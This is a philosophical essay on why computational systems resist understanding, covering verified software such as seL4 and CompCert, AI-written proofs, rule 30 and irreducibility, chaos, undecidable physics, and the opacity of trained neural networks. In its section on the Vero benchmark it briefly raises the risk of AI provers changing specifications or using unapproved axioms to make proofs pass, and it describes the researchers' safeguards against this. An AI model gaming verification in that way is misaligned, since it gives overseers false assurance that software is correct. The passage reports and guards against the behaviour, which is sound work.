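Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. Suppose a program counts the "yes" votes among 100 people. It branches once for each person, adding 1 to a total if that person voted yes, so it has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, one for each way the votes could go. But it is easy to prove that the total always equals the number of yes votes so far. Both start at 0. A yes raises both by 1, and a no changes neither, so they are still equal after the last vote.

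This proof considers only two cases and covers all 2¹⁰⁰ paths. A statement that stays true at every step is called an invariant. By reasoning about a program, someone can prove something about every path even when there are too many paths to run.

Some proofs need little human reasoning. In model checking, a tool searches a finite description of a system for states that would violate the specification. One formula in the description can represent an enormous number of states. Symons and Horner report that model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. A model checker also found mistakes in a system for protecting buildings against earthquakes, and some of those mistakes would have made the buildings less safe.

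In their earlier paper on finite agents, Symons and Horner object that model checking works only for programs written in a restricted language, and that the tool is itself a program that needs checking. The first point is a real limitation, although many useful programs can be written within it. The second leads to a regress if every checker needs another checker. Proof assistants, which people use to write large formal proofs, shorten the regress by checking every step of a proof with a fairly small core. People still have to trust that core, but they can examine it once and use it for every proof.

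### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

The best-known verified programs are much longer than 300 lines. One of them, seL4, is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a language close to the processor's own instructions. At one branch per ten lines, the C code would have about 10²⁶² paths. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the C code conforms to an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel is free of common errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for its data.

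Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone (2009) write in *Experience Report* that the proof is more than 150,000 lines long, or about 17 lines for every line of C. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) puts the effort at 22 person-years.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, and the code that starts the kernel were all correct. The seL4 project has since removed the compiler from this list by using an automatic tool to prove that the compiled code matches the C code, as long as the compiler uses only moderate optimisation. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists assumptions including that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct (in the version for ARM processors), that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that the kernel properly manages certain fast memories in the processor. The project attributes such assumptions to its limited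 resources rather than to any limit of formal verification. That is plausible for the assembly code, but no proof about a program can show that a particular chip has no manufacturing fault.

A proof also can't show that the specification describes what people want. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares a specification to a contract in which someone may have said something they did not mean. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that "verified" does not mean "no bugs", and that not all configurations of seL4 have been verified.

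CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the original C program allows. The proof took 6 person-years and 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the compiler, according to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*. It assumes that its formal descriptions of C and the assembly language are accurate, and it leaves out the later step that turns assembly code into a file the processor can run. Symons and Horner use compilers as an example of software that nobody could test exhaustively, because the part of a C++ compiler that reads the source code must have at least 10⁴⁵ paths. Despite its limits, the CompCert proof is strong evidence against reading too much into the number of paths, because it didn't require testing every one.

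### Proofs written with AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand. Machine learning has begun to change this. According to the paper, a system from 2020 proved 19.4 per cent of 501 theorems from CompCert, and one from 2024 proved 48.3 per cent of a smaller set of 118. The sets differ, so the two figures don't measure progress exactly. The paper also notes that the usual benchmarks mostly omit programs that do several things at once or share memory, which are harder to verify. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) apply language models to proofs about seL4.

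*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The AI either received working code and had to prove that the code met every specification, or had to write both the code and the proofs. The best system, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects when it had to write both, with 90 minutes for each project. It proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications, so it often failed on only part of a project. The specifications it didn't prove tended to need an invariant that several proofs could share, which it had not found.

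No one has to trust the AI's reasoning in an AI-written proof, because the proof assistant checks each step. But someone still has to prevent the AI from changing the task. Ye and colleagues blocked changes to the specifications and rejected proofs that relied on unapproved axioms. They also let the AI systems prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

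### Which observers these limits bind

The limit on testing every path applies to every finite observer, including the post-human agent that Symons and Horner imagine, but not to an ideal observer, who could test any finite number of paths. The limit applies to finite observers only when they check paths one by one. A lone expert can verify the vote-counting program in a minute without doing so.

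The undecidability of the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out a single method for checking all programs, even for the ideal observer. They don't show that any particular program in practical use is one people could never verify. The more immediate obstacle for a team verifying a particular program is the amount of work. This obstacle is at least partly observer-based, because better tools and more skilful people reduce it while the program stays the same.

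But some of the skill in formal verification goes into writing programs that are easy to verify. Symons and Horner note that engineers deliberately give ordinary pacemaker software very few execution paths, because an untested one could harm the patient. The seL4 team designed its kernel with verification in mind. This skill helps by changing the system, as good architecture does in Newman's argument.

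Ye and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much each kind of skill contributes. In five cases, an AI system replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and then proved all 250 specifications. It had proved 201 of them with the original code, so most did not require the change, and with more time it might have proved some of the other 49 without it too. Being free to write the code was not an advantage overall. Counting each attempt by each AI system separately, 13 projects were complete only when the AI wrote the code, and 17 only when it received the code.

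It is unclear what anyone would prove about a climate model. A scientist might show that the code solves its equations to within a stated error, but this would not tell her whether the equations describe the climate correctly, or why the model gave a rise of 0.44 metres. The seL4 team has an abstract specification of its kernel as well as a proof. Someone who wants to know what the kernel does can read the specification instead of the C code, because the proof shows that the two agree. This gives her much of what Creel calls functional transparency, but nobody has a comparable description of a climate model.

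## Processes that cannot be predicted faster than they run

The proof about the vote-counting program settled the outcome of 2¹⁰⁰ paths without anyone running them. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the physicist Stephen Wolfram suspects that many processes allow no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after n steps with substantially less work than it takes to run all n steps.

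### Rule 30 by hand

A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, together with a rule that gives every cell its next value. In rule 30, that value depends on the cell's left neighbour p, the cell itself q, and its right neighbour r:

next value = (p + q + r + qr) mod 2,

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. Here are the first steps from a row with a single 1. All the cells further out are 0.

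| Step | Row | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |

At step 1, for example, the centre cell and both its neighbours are 1. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the centre cell becomes 0 at step 2. The pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step, so n steps take 3 + 5 + … + (2n + 1) = n² + 2n updates. A million steps take about 10¹² updates.

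Rule 150 is the same without the product qr, and it does have a shortcut. The cell just beside the centre at step n is 1 if n + 1, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros, and 0 otherwise. At step 999,999, n + 1 is a million, which ends in six zeros in binary, so the cell is 0.

Nobody has found such a shortcut for the centre column of rule 30. The column doesn't start repeating within the first billion steps, and 1s make up 500,025,038 of its first billion values. Wolfram has run many statistical tests on it and found no significant departure from randomness, and he has failed to find a neural network that predicts it. This is only moderately good evidence that no shortcut exists. He also describes a rule with four possible values per cell whose centre column looks random at first, then seems to settle on one value after 251 steps and keeps it for at least a million more.

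In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for showing whether finding the nth cell of rule 30's centre column takes computational effort at least proportional to n. Running the rule takes effort proportional to n², so even if the answer is yes, a faster method could exist that finds the millionth cell in about a million operations instead of about 10¹². Wolfram expects that some saving below n² is possible.

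Parts of the pattern have shortcuts. The diagonals parallel to the right-hand edge repeat, and Rowland, in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2006), computed the outermost 121 that contain any 1s up to row 2⁴⁰, about a trillion rows down. Nersissian, in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), gives formulas for such diagonals that need no simulation of earlier rows. But he also proves that their periods grow without limit further into the pattern, and finding each formula itself takes work. These shortcuts help little with the centre column, because it crosses a new diagonal at every step.

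*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column ever settles on a constant value if the starting row has at least one 1 but only finitely many. Whether the centre column could settle into a longer cycle is still unknown.

### What mathematicians have proved

The simple definition of irreducibility needs refining. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), the intuitive idea is that no formula gives step n directly, so one has to go through all the earlier steps. But a program could compute a slightly altered version of every row of an automaton and correct only the last one. This would not be a shortcut, even though the program never goes through the automaton's own earlier rows.

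Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, define a process as irreducible if every program that can find its nth state, for all n, must produce along the way some data from which each earlier state can be quickly recovered. They prove that no such program can then be faster than the most efficient step-by-step run by more than a constant factor. The definition has to cover all n together, because for a single n a program could just print a stored answer. The term therefore does not strictly apply to a single finished run, such as the climate run that gave a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres.

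Zwirn and Delahaye leave open the problem of proving that any particular process meets their definition. Their candidates include rule 30 and the powers of 2 written in decimal, but the second looks like a mistake, because it has a shortcut that is easy to overlook. Reaching 2¹⁰²⁴ from 2 takes 1,023 doublings. Repeated squaring, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and so on, takes only ten multiplications. The numbers become long, but with fast multiplication methods, squaring still takes far less total work than doubling when the exponent is large.

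Another of their candidates is rule 110, which uses the same three cells as rule 30 but a different table of outcomes. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that from a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general method can therefore answer every question about its long-run behaviour, because such a method would solve the halting problem. As Wolfram points out, universality implies nothing about what happens from one given starting row or about how long a particular result takes to compute. For example, if rule 110 starts from a row of 0s, it produces only 0s forever.

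A stronger result concerns predictions over a limited number of steps. In 2006 Neary and Woods proved that finding the value of a cell in rule 110 after n steps, from any given starting row, is P-complete. This means that the problem is feasible and that every other feasible problem can be translated into it with little computation. If many processors could share the prediction so that the time grew only with a fixed power of the logarithm of n, every feasible computation could be sped up in a similar way. Most computer scientists think such a general speed-up is impossible, but nobody has proved it. P-completeness also doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up, such as a method that takes n operations instead of n².

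Anyone can work out the next state of an irreducible process from its rule, but no one can work out its distant states without running the process. More speed helps a little. For rule 30, a computer a hundred times as fast gets about ten times as far in the same time, but *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) explains that it does so by performing the same steps sooner. More skill doesn't help because there is no shortcut to find, and neither does more precision, because the observer already has the exact starting row. Irreducibility stops observers who need the answer before a machine of equal speed could finish the run. An ideal observer can run the process, so irreducibility can't provide an example of fundamental opacity.

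The philosopher Mark Bedau used a closely related idea in 1997 to define *weak emergence*. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's small-scale rules and outside conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. The near balance of 0s and 1s in rule 30's centre column is a candidate, but the nested pattern of rule 150 is not, because it can be derived directly with algebra.

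Bedau meant weak emergence to be a fact about the system, regardless of what anyone has discovered. This makes it hard to establish, since one would have to show that the behavior can't be derived without a simulation. If someone proved without one that 0s and 1s balance in rule 30, the balance would turn out never to have been weakly emergent.

### A chaotic process with an exact formula

Chaos also makes prediction difficult, because small errors about the starting state grow very quickly. A standard example is the map x → 4x(1 − x), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into another number in that range. Starting from 0.3, it gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376.

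This map has an exact solution. Write the starting number as sin²θ, for some angle θ. Then

4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step doubles the angle, and the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ).

With this formula, an observer who knows the starting number exactly can calculate a much later value without working through the steps in between. If θ is 36°, the starting number is about 0.345. The next angles are 72°, 144°, 288° and 576°. Since sin² repeats every 180°, the last two are equivalent to 108° and 36°, so the angles repeat. The values alternate between 0.345 and 0.905, and after a million steps the value is 0.345 again.

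Suppose the angle is really 36.001°, which changes the starting number by less than 0.00002. The error in the angle doubles at every step. After 10 steps it is about 1°, and the value is 0.329 instead of 0.345. After 16 steps it is more than 65°, and the value is 0.960 instead of 0.345.

Errors in x also roughly double at each step, on average. An error of 10⁻¹⁵ grows by a factor of about 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ in 50 steps. It is then as large as the range from 0 to 1, and the prediction is worthless from that point on. Having a formula for a process is therefore not enough to predict it, because prediction requires a starting value more exact than any measurement can supply.

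An observer who has measured the start can't predict the map's later states, but can understand why, because the map doubles any measurement error along with the angle at each step. More speed doesn't help, and neither does more skill, since the observer already has the exact solution. More precision helps very little, because a measurement ten times as precise extends the prediction by only about three steps, and predicting 1,000 steps would require around 300 decimal digits. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't be enough unless the observer knew the start exactly without having to measure it. Vastola reports that weather models are chaotic in this way, and that even the best instruments and the most suitable model are thought to be useless for forecasts more than a few weeks ahead.

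A computer simulation is unusual because its starting state is a file, so an observer can have every digit of it. Repeating a chaotic run with the same program on the same machine gives the same result. However, 4x(1 − x) and 4x − 4x² are equal in algebra, but a computer that keeps about 16 digits rounds them differently. Two programs that start from the same x and repeatedly apply one expression each typically disagree completely after 50 or 60 steps.

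### Moore's pinball machine

Even an observer who knew the exact starting state of some idealised systems could not predict what they would do. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes one that Cris Moore designed on paper in 1990 as a graduate student at Cornell University. It resembles a pinball machine. A player fills a box with bumpers and fires a ball into it from a chosen point along its open bottom edge.

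The ball's starting position is described by a number with infinitely many digits, which serve as a computer's memory. Some curved bumpers shift the digits so that distant ones become more significant, much as doubling the angle does in the chaotic map. Bumpers with the opposite curve shift them back. A suitable arrangement can run any program by combining these shifts with operations that change the digits. The ball leaves the box when the program stops, so a general method for deciding whether the ball will ever leave would solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

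Only the ball's long-run fate is hidden. An observer can work out the next bounce with high-school physics and explain it by the arrangement of bumpers. If the ball eventually leaves, a faster simulation will show this sooner, but if it never leaves, no amount of waiting will confirm that. More precision cannot help an observer who already knows the position exactly. For particular arrangements, a more skilled observer may find a proof that the ball stays in or gets out. But even the ideal observer has no method that works for every arrangement unless that observer can also answer undecidable questions.

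Physicists and mathematicians have since found undecidable questions in systems of more practical interest. One concerns the spectral gap, the energy needed to move a material out of its lowest energy state. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can decide, from a description of how a material's particles interact, whether it has such a gap. Cubitt, Pérez-García and others extended the proof in 2020 from a grid of particles to a chain. In 2024 Cubitt, James Purcell and Zhi Li described a material that changes phase at an unpredictable point as a magnetic field grows stronger.

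In 2021 Eva Miranda and three colleagues constructed a similar example in fluids, a flow in which no general method can decide whether a floating object will ever reach a certain region. These results don't prevent anyone from calculating a property of a particular material, such as the energy gap of copper.

All of these systems involve something infinite, such as an endless grid of particles or a position with infinitely many digits. Anything in a laboratory is finite, so in principle one could list all its configurations. Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore considers this kind of dismissal solipsistic, and other physicists note that science depends on infinite idealisations. Climate scientists, for instance, treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can calculate it molecule by molecule.

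That is a good reason to care about undecidable equations, but it doesn't make a climate program undecidable. On a real computer the program has only finitely many possible states, so an ideal observer could find out how it behaves in the long run.

### Whether an unpredictable process is opaque

These limits on prediction matter for opacity only if someone who can't predict a process also fails to understand it. Zwirn and Delahaye come close to assuming this. They suggest that nobody could understand consciousness if the process leading from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, because understanding something means being able to predict it, or at least to anticipate intuitively what will happen.

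But people understand many things that they can't predict in detail. Physicists can't follow the chaotic motion of the molecules in a gas, but as Vastola notes, they can often describe the gas by its temperature and pressure. Nobody can forecast the weather in London for a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January, and the tilt of the Earth's axis explains why. People can also predict without understanding. A scientist who reruns HadCM3 with the same code and settings can expect it to give 0.44 metres again, even if she doesn't know why.

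The chaotic map supports this objection very well. For almost every starting number (the start at 36° is one exception), the doubled angles spread evenly over the range from 0° to 180°. The value sin²θ is below 0.25 when θ is less than 30° or more than 150°, and above 0.75 when θ is between 60° and 120°. Each case covers a third of the range, so in the long run x spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third above 0.75, and a third in between. It would be odd to call the map opaque when the doubling that ruins detailed predictions also explains this regularity.

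Rule 30 supports the objection only in part. If a fair coin decides each cell of the starting row, any given cell has a probability of exactly 1/2 of being 1 at every later step, according to a theorem in *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026). The published proof relies on the false claim that adding a fair random bit to any other bit, mod 2, gives a fair bit even if the two are dependent. A bit added to itself, for example, always gives 0. The theorem is still true, because after t steps a cell's value is the starting value t places to its left plus, mod 2, a quantity that depends only on starting cells further to the right. The coin toss for that leftmost cell is independent of the others, so the sum is fair too.

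The theorem doesn't apply to a row that starts with a single 1. In the first billion steps from that row, 0s and 1s are almost equally common, but nobody can explain why or prove that the balance will continue. The process is therefore still opaque in an important respect, despite this coarse regularity.

Undecidability can also affect the coarse regularities. Vastola lists thermalisation, the tendency of many systems to settle into equilibrium, among the reasons people can make sense of complicated physical systems. In 2021 Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto described an idealised material in which it is impossible to predict whether energy will spread evenly. Their result means that no general method can identify every system that will thermalise, although statistical mechanics works very well for ordinary gases.

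The objection is therefore right that being unpredictable doesn't make a process opaque, but whether anyone can explain its coarse behaviour has to be settled case by case. The sea-level rise of 0.44 metres is a coarse quantity, a global average over more than a century, so chaotic weather is probably not the main reason a scientist can't explain it. Irreducibility could matter more, because if the model allows no shortcut, the scientist would have to run it again to find out exactly what a different treatment of clouds would have done.

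Rerunning a model can also lead to an explanation, as it did for the team that found its model's temperatures were too high mainly because of the clouds. The team still needed simulations to find the exact temperatures, but it knew why they were too high.

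## Why trained neural networks are opaque to their makers

The climate scientists who traced their model's excess heat to the clouds could start from a list of parts, because programmers had written each part to do a particular job, such as producing clouds. The makers of a trained neural network have no such list. They can look up every weight and every line of code, and *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) stresses that the mathematics of these networks is fully open to inspection. Yet the makers usually can't say what the network has learned. Philosophers have attributed this to how training produces the weights, what the network picks up from its data, and how the weights behave during training.

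### A network that adjusts itself

Boge and Grünke take their example from Baldi and colleagues, who in 2014 trained networks to recognise signs of new particles in simulated collisions. Each network had five hidden layers, the layers between input and output, with 300 units in each. If every unit passes its value to every unit in the next layer, the number of paths through the hidden layers is

300⁵ = 2.43 × 10¹².

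This network is tiny by present standards. It has 4 × 300² = 360,000 weights between its hidden layers, whereas some networks now have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, according to Boge in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*.

The number of paths alone does not make the network opaque. If the units only multiplied and added, a single table of 300 × 300 = 90,000 numbers could replace all 2.43 trillion paths, with one number for the total effect of each unit in the first hidden layer on each unit in the last. But each unit also applies a rule to its total, such as replacing negative totals with 0. Under that rule, a unit with a negative total blocks every path through it, and different inputs block different units, so no single table is right for all inputs.

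Boge and Grünke think size and complexity explain only part of this opacity. Scientists who build a simulation repeatedly tune it themselves, but in training a program adjusts the weights, sometimes over tens of thousands of passes through the data, and nobody directs the individual steps. The final weights do not show what those steps were. In the small network worked out by hand earlier, the weight v started at −1 and moved to −1.5, then −1.75, and on towards −2. If it had started at −3, it would have moved to −2.5, then −2.25, and also towards −2. After 20 steps both versions are within a millionth of −2, so someone who reads "−2.000" in the file cannot tell whether v started at −1 or −3.

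The makers can easily prevent this loss by saving the weights after every step, or by keeping the starting weights and the order of the data so that they can repeat the training. People can also often understand what a network does without knowing the path its weights took during training. For example, a reader can know that the small network marks "exactly one" without knowing where v started.

The loss of the designer's reasons is more serious. The physicists at ATLAS based each part of their simulation on a physical model. Even the climate programmer who set a value decades ago and never wrote down why had some reason for it. But nobody had a reason for a particular weight in a trained network, except that changing it lowered the error. A complete record of the training would list millions of small changes, each with that same reason. So the makers are hardly better placed to understand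 the network than any other expert who has the same files.

A trained network's weights have no designer's reasons behind them because training produced them, and this is true for any observer. It may still be possible to work out what the weights do. Biologists know what the human heart does, although nobody designed it.

People can also learn about the training itself. Boge and Grünke describe a 2017 study by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who trained networks with one to seven hidden layers to give yes-or-no answers about 4,096 patterns of points on a sphere. They repeated the training from 50 random starts and measured how much information each layer carried about the pattern and about the right answer. The layers gained information about the answer in a short early phase, then lost unneeded information about the pattern in a much longer one. Saxe and colleagues later found that this result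 depends critically on the rule the units apply to their totals, so it is not a general law of training. The study still shows that opacity caused by the method can shrink while the method stays the same.

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard argues that two kinds of opacity each come from only one of five common properties of these networks. If he is right, a network without the relevant property would not be opaque in that way. He defines one kind, "training-opacity", as the inability of experts to tell by inspection how the training data produced the weights. This definition leaves open whether experts could tell by using better methods than inspection.

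### What the network picks up from the data

Since 2022, Boge has argued that the opacity of neural networks has two dimensions: how a network learns and works, and what it has learned. In his 2025 restatement, he says it remains unclear exactly what an AI system "finds out", meaning what information it extracts from data in which people can hardly recognise it. He considers this second dimension unique to AI. The makers of a climate simulation may not know how it reached a result, but they know what information about air and water they put into it.

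The networks of Baldi and colleagues show why this matters. Physicists normally help a program to recognise a new particle by calculating useful quantities from the raw measurements. One such quantity is the invariant mass m of a particle that has decayed into two others. In units where the speed of light is 1,

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²,

where E₁ and E₂ are the energies of the two products and p₁ and p₂ are their momenta, which have a direction as well as a size. Suppose that two very light particles each have an energy of 500 GeV (a unit of energy) and a momentum of the same size. If they fly off in opposite directions, the momenta cancel and m is 1,000 GeV. If they fly off at right angles, m² is 1,000,000 − 500,000 = 500,000, and m is about 707 GeV. The energies are the same in both cases, so a program that looked at energies alone would miss the difference.

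Baldi and colleagues trained their networks on 2.6 million simulated collisions. According to Boge and Grünke, deep networks given only the raw measurements did better than networks with one hidden layer that were also given the physicists' quantities. Adding those quantities improved the deep networks only slightly. More surprisingly, the deep networks did worse with the physicists' quantities alone. The raw measurements therefore seem to contain something useful that those quantities leave out, but the result does not show what it is.

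Chang and colleagues tried to find out what information a network uses by removing some of it from the data. They simulated a hypothetical particle with a mass of 1,000 GeV that decays into an electron and a positron, and trained a network to tell these pairs from ordinary ones. Then they weighted the events so that every mass range counted equally. If 1,000 events of one kind fall in one range and 10 in another, each event in the first gets a weight of 1/1,000 and each in the second gets 1/10. After this, mass no longer helps to separate the new particle's pairs from the ordinary ones.

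They scored the network on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one version of the simulation, erasing the mass lowered the score to about 0.5. In another version, where the particle interacted with other particles less symmetrically, the score stayed above 0.6 until they also erased a quantity related to the directions in which the electron and positron flew off. It then fell to about 0.5, so the network had evidently relied on both kinds of information.

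Boge infers that the network must have discovered these quantities itself. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the network needed information that the mass carries. A network that calculated m², or some other number that rises and falls with the mass, would have failed in the same way. Chang and colleagues also knew what to erase because they had designed the particle. A physicist using a network to search for something unexpected would not know this. Boge and Grünke make the same point when they say that the method works best alongside physical intuition.

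The two studies suggest that the dimensions are separate. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby learned about the training process from patterns that did not represent anything in particular, and Chang and colleagues learned what their network used without examining its weights.

It is less clear that the second dimension is unique to AI. A dog trained to pick out one person's luggage may do this perfectly while its trainer has no idea which smell it goes by. Boge himself doesn't think that AI makes opacity any deeper, and he finds delegating discovery to a device less novel than it looks. He says that makers of measuring instruments know only up to a point how their own products behave. After installing a new innermost layer of sensors in the ATLAS detector in 2014, the physicists who had built it still had to use particle collisions to map the material in it, including the small electrical components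 on its surface.

Boge adds that size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Even in a network small enough for a person to inspect completely, it is not clear at first what each unit contributes.

### Sullivan's alternative

Emily Sullivan argued in a 2022 article that uncertainty about how such networks connect to empirical evidence, rather than their opacity, stops scientists from using them to understand the world. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups of pieces move around a board. Even if each piece needs only a modest share of neighbours from its own group to stay put, the groups end up largely separated. Someone can learn this from the model without knowing what programming language it uses, or whether it runs on a computer at all. But to learn why real cities are segregated, they need evidence that real people choose their homes in a similar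 way.

Boge replies that this doesn't go far enough, because with a neural network it is also unclear what information the model has extracted. AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids, partly supports him. Experiments have determined about 300,000 protein structures, and AI has now predicted more than 200 million. The predictions are accurate enough to have contributed to a Nobel Prize, so plenty of evidence connects the program's output to the world. But Boge notes that the predictions don't explain why a protein folds as it does.

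Sullivan could answer that scientists need evidence that whatever the network relies on also plays a part in real folding, and that accurate output doesn't provide it. That seems right, but they can't collect such evidence until they know what the network relies on, which is Boge's point. An explanation of the world needs both that knowledge and the evidence. If a hospital found that its network recognised cancer partly from a label printed on the scans, it would know what the network had learned, but also that the label had nothing to do with tumours.

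Their disagreement is also about a different kind of understanding from the one that defines opacity here. Sullivan asks what helps people understand proteins or cities. People could fully understand how a network works, as they would with the hospital's network if someone had traced everything it did, and still learn little about proteins or cities from it.

### Representational opacity

Humphreys first defined opacity for simulations and later proposed the term "representational opacity" for neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains that the term covers both how a network builds its internal representations and the representations themselves, which are implicit and distributed. They are implicit because an observer has to infer what they refer to, often without knowing which inferences to make. They are distributed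 because many units together represent each feature, and those units also help to represent many other features.

A made-up case with two units shows what this involves. Let M be a particle's mass and A the angle at which it flies, both in suitable units, and suppose that the units calculate

a = M + A and b = M − A.

If the mass M is 5 and the angle A is 2, then unit a is 7 and unit b is 3. Neither unit represents the mass, but an observer who knows how the units encode the two values can recover the mass as (7 + 3)/2 = 5 and the angle as (7 − 3)/2 = 2. So a distributed representation need not be opaque, but an observer of a real network doesn't know which of the endless possible combinations of units to try.

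The features a trained network represents may in some cases match no familiar quantity. Alvarado and Humphreys wrote in 2017 that opaque representations "have features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and asked whether some of them are permanently unknowable. In Ratti's example, psychiatrists who prepare brain images for a learning program may choose features they understand, such as the thickness of the cortex, but a network that constructs its own features may use measurements that no psychiatrist has a word for.

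Duede questions whether there is always something to know about what the parts of a neural network represent. In an ordinary statistical formula that predicts a person's weight from height and age, each number has a meaning. One of them, for example, is the extra weight that goes with an extra centimetre of height. Physicists have modelled flowing liquids with a grid of points and a few simple rules, and this model can get the overall flow right even though its points don't represent particular drops of liquid. Duede thinks neural networks are more like the grid, and argues that there is no good general reason to believe that single units, layers or weights stand for particular aspects of the world.

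If Duede is right, an observer may be unable to say what a unit represents because there is no fact to find, just as there is no fact about the exact share each of two multiplied errors contributes. But his conclusion is about the evidence available in 2023. He concedes that opacity prevents a direct check, and later interpretability research could support a different conclusion.

Ratti accepts that representational opacity is real but argues that it matters only for some purposes. Cancer researchers who want to know how a tumour develops need a model whose parts correspond to genes, proteins and their interactions, and a large network doesn't provide one. Researchers who only want to sort tumours into types can compare the network's answers with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti is right that the purpose affects which facts are relevant, but what a network represents can still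 matter for sorting. He himself mentions networks that classify scans by non-medical information in the image, and researchers sorting tumours would want to know if their network did this.

### An observer with other concepts

One objection to calling the opacity system-based is that it depends on which concepts the observers have. Observers who had never thought of mass or angle but had everyday words for M + A and M − A would find the two-unit network easy to understand, since each unit represents one familiar thing. If they met a program that stored M and A separately, they would find that representation distributed, because M is half the sum of their two quantities and A is half the difference. The arithmetic is the same in both directions, and nothing in the network makes one pair of concepts the right one.

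Representational opacity therefore depends on the fit between the network and the observer, like the mismatch Burrell described. People can improve the fit by acquiring new concepts. Nobody had the concept of invariant mass before the twentieth century, and physicists now teach it to undergraduates. Alvarado and Humphreys' question about permanent unknowability remains open, but lacking a word for something now is little evidence that we always will.

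The objection has a limit, though. New concepts help only if the network's behaviour has a pattern for them to capture. Suppose someone attaches a random "yes" or "no" to each of a million images and trains a network to reproduce the answers. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can learn random labels in this way. What would a helpful description of the result look like? The labels form a list of N = 1,000,000 binary digits, and there are 2ᴺ possible lists. There are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻²⁰ descriptions more than 20 digits shorter than the list, so in any given language fewer than one list in a million has one. For nearly all such lists, no observer could do much better than to repeat the whole thing. (An observer could invent a single word for this particular list, but then the million digits would be in her dictionary.)

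That obstacle lies in the system, specifically in the data that shaped it. But this is an odd reason to call the network opaque, because an ideal observer could hold the entire list in mind and would have no further insight to find. A human who knew how the network came about would also understand why its answers follow no rule.

Useful networks, unlike a list of random answers, can handle inputs they weren't trained on. The networks in the collider studies did well on new collisions, so they must have picked up some regularity. An observer with suitable concepts could describe at least that part more briefly than by listing the weights. How much shorter the description could be depends on the network, but humans may not have the concepts needed to write it.

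### Learning as a complex system

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl trace opacity to the training process. To explain why training so often surprises researchers, they compare a network's weights during training with natural systems such as animal populations. One such surprise is "grokking", when a network that has long since mastered its training examples suddenly becomes good at new ones. Stein and Raidl argue that three properties of training contribute to opacity and that nobody could remove them without changing how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

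The first property Stein and Raidl discuss is sensitivity to the starting weights. They mean that training depends heavily on the strategy for choosing these weights, not that tiny errors grow, as in chaos. Programmers normally draw the weights at random from some distribution. Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2015 that a network failed to train with one distribution and succeeded with another that differed only in its spread. In a 2010 study by Glorot and Bengio, the choice changed the error on new examples by as much as 12 per cent for one type of unit. Stein and Raidl conclude that researchers lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee a result's general character without exact calculation and to control it.

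In the case of He and colleagues, however, a short calculation explains a good deal. Suppose each unit adds up n inputs, with random weights whose average is 0 and whose spread is s. The average square of its total is then n·s² times the average square of its inputs. About half the totals are negative, and replacing them with 0 halves the average square. So each layer multiplies it by

n·s²/2.

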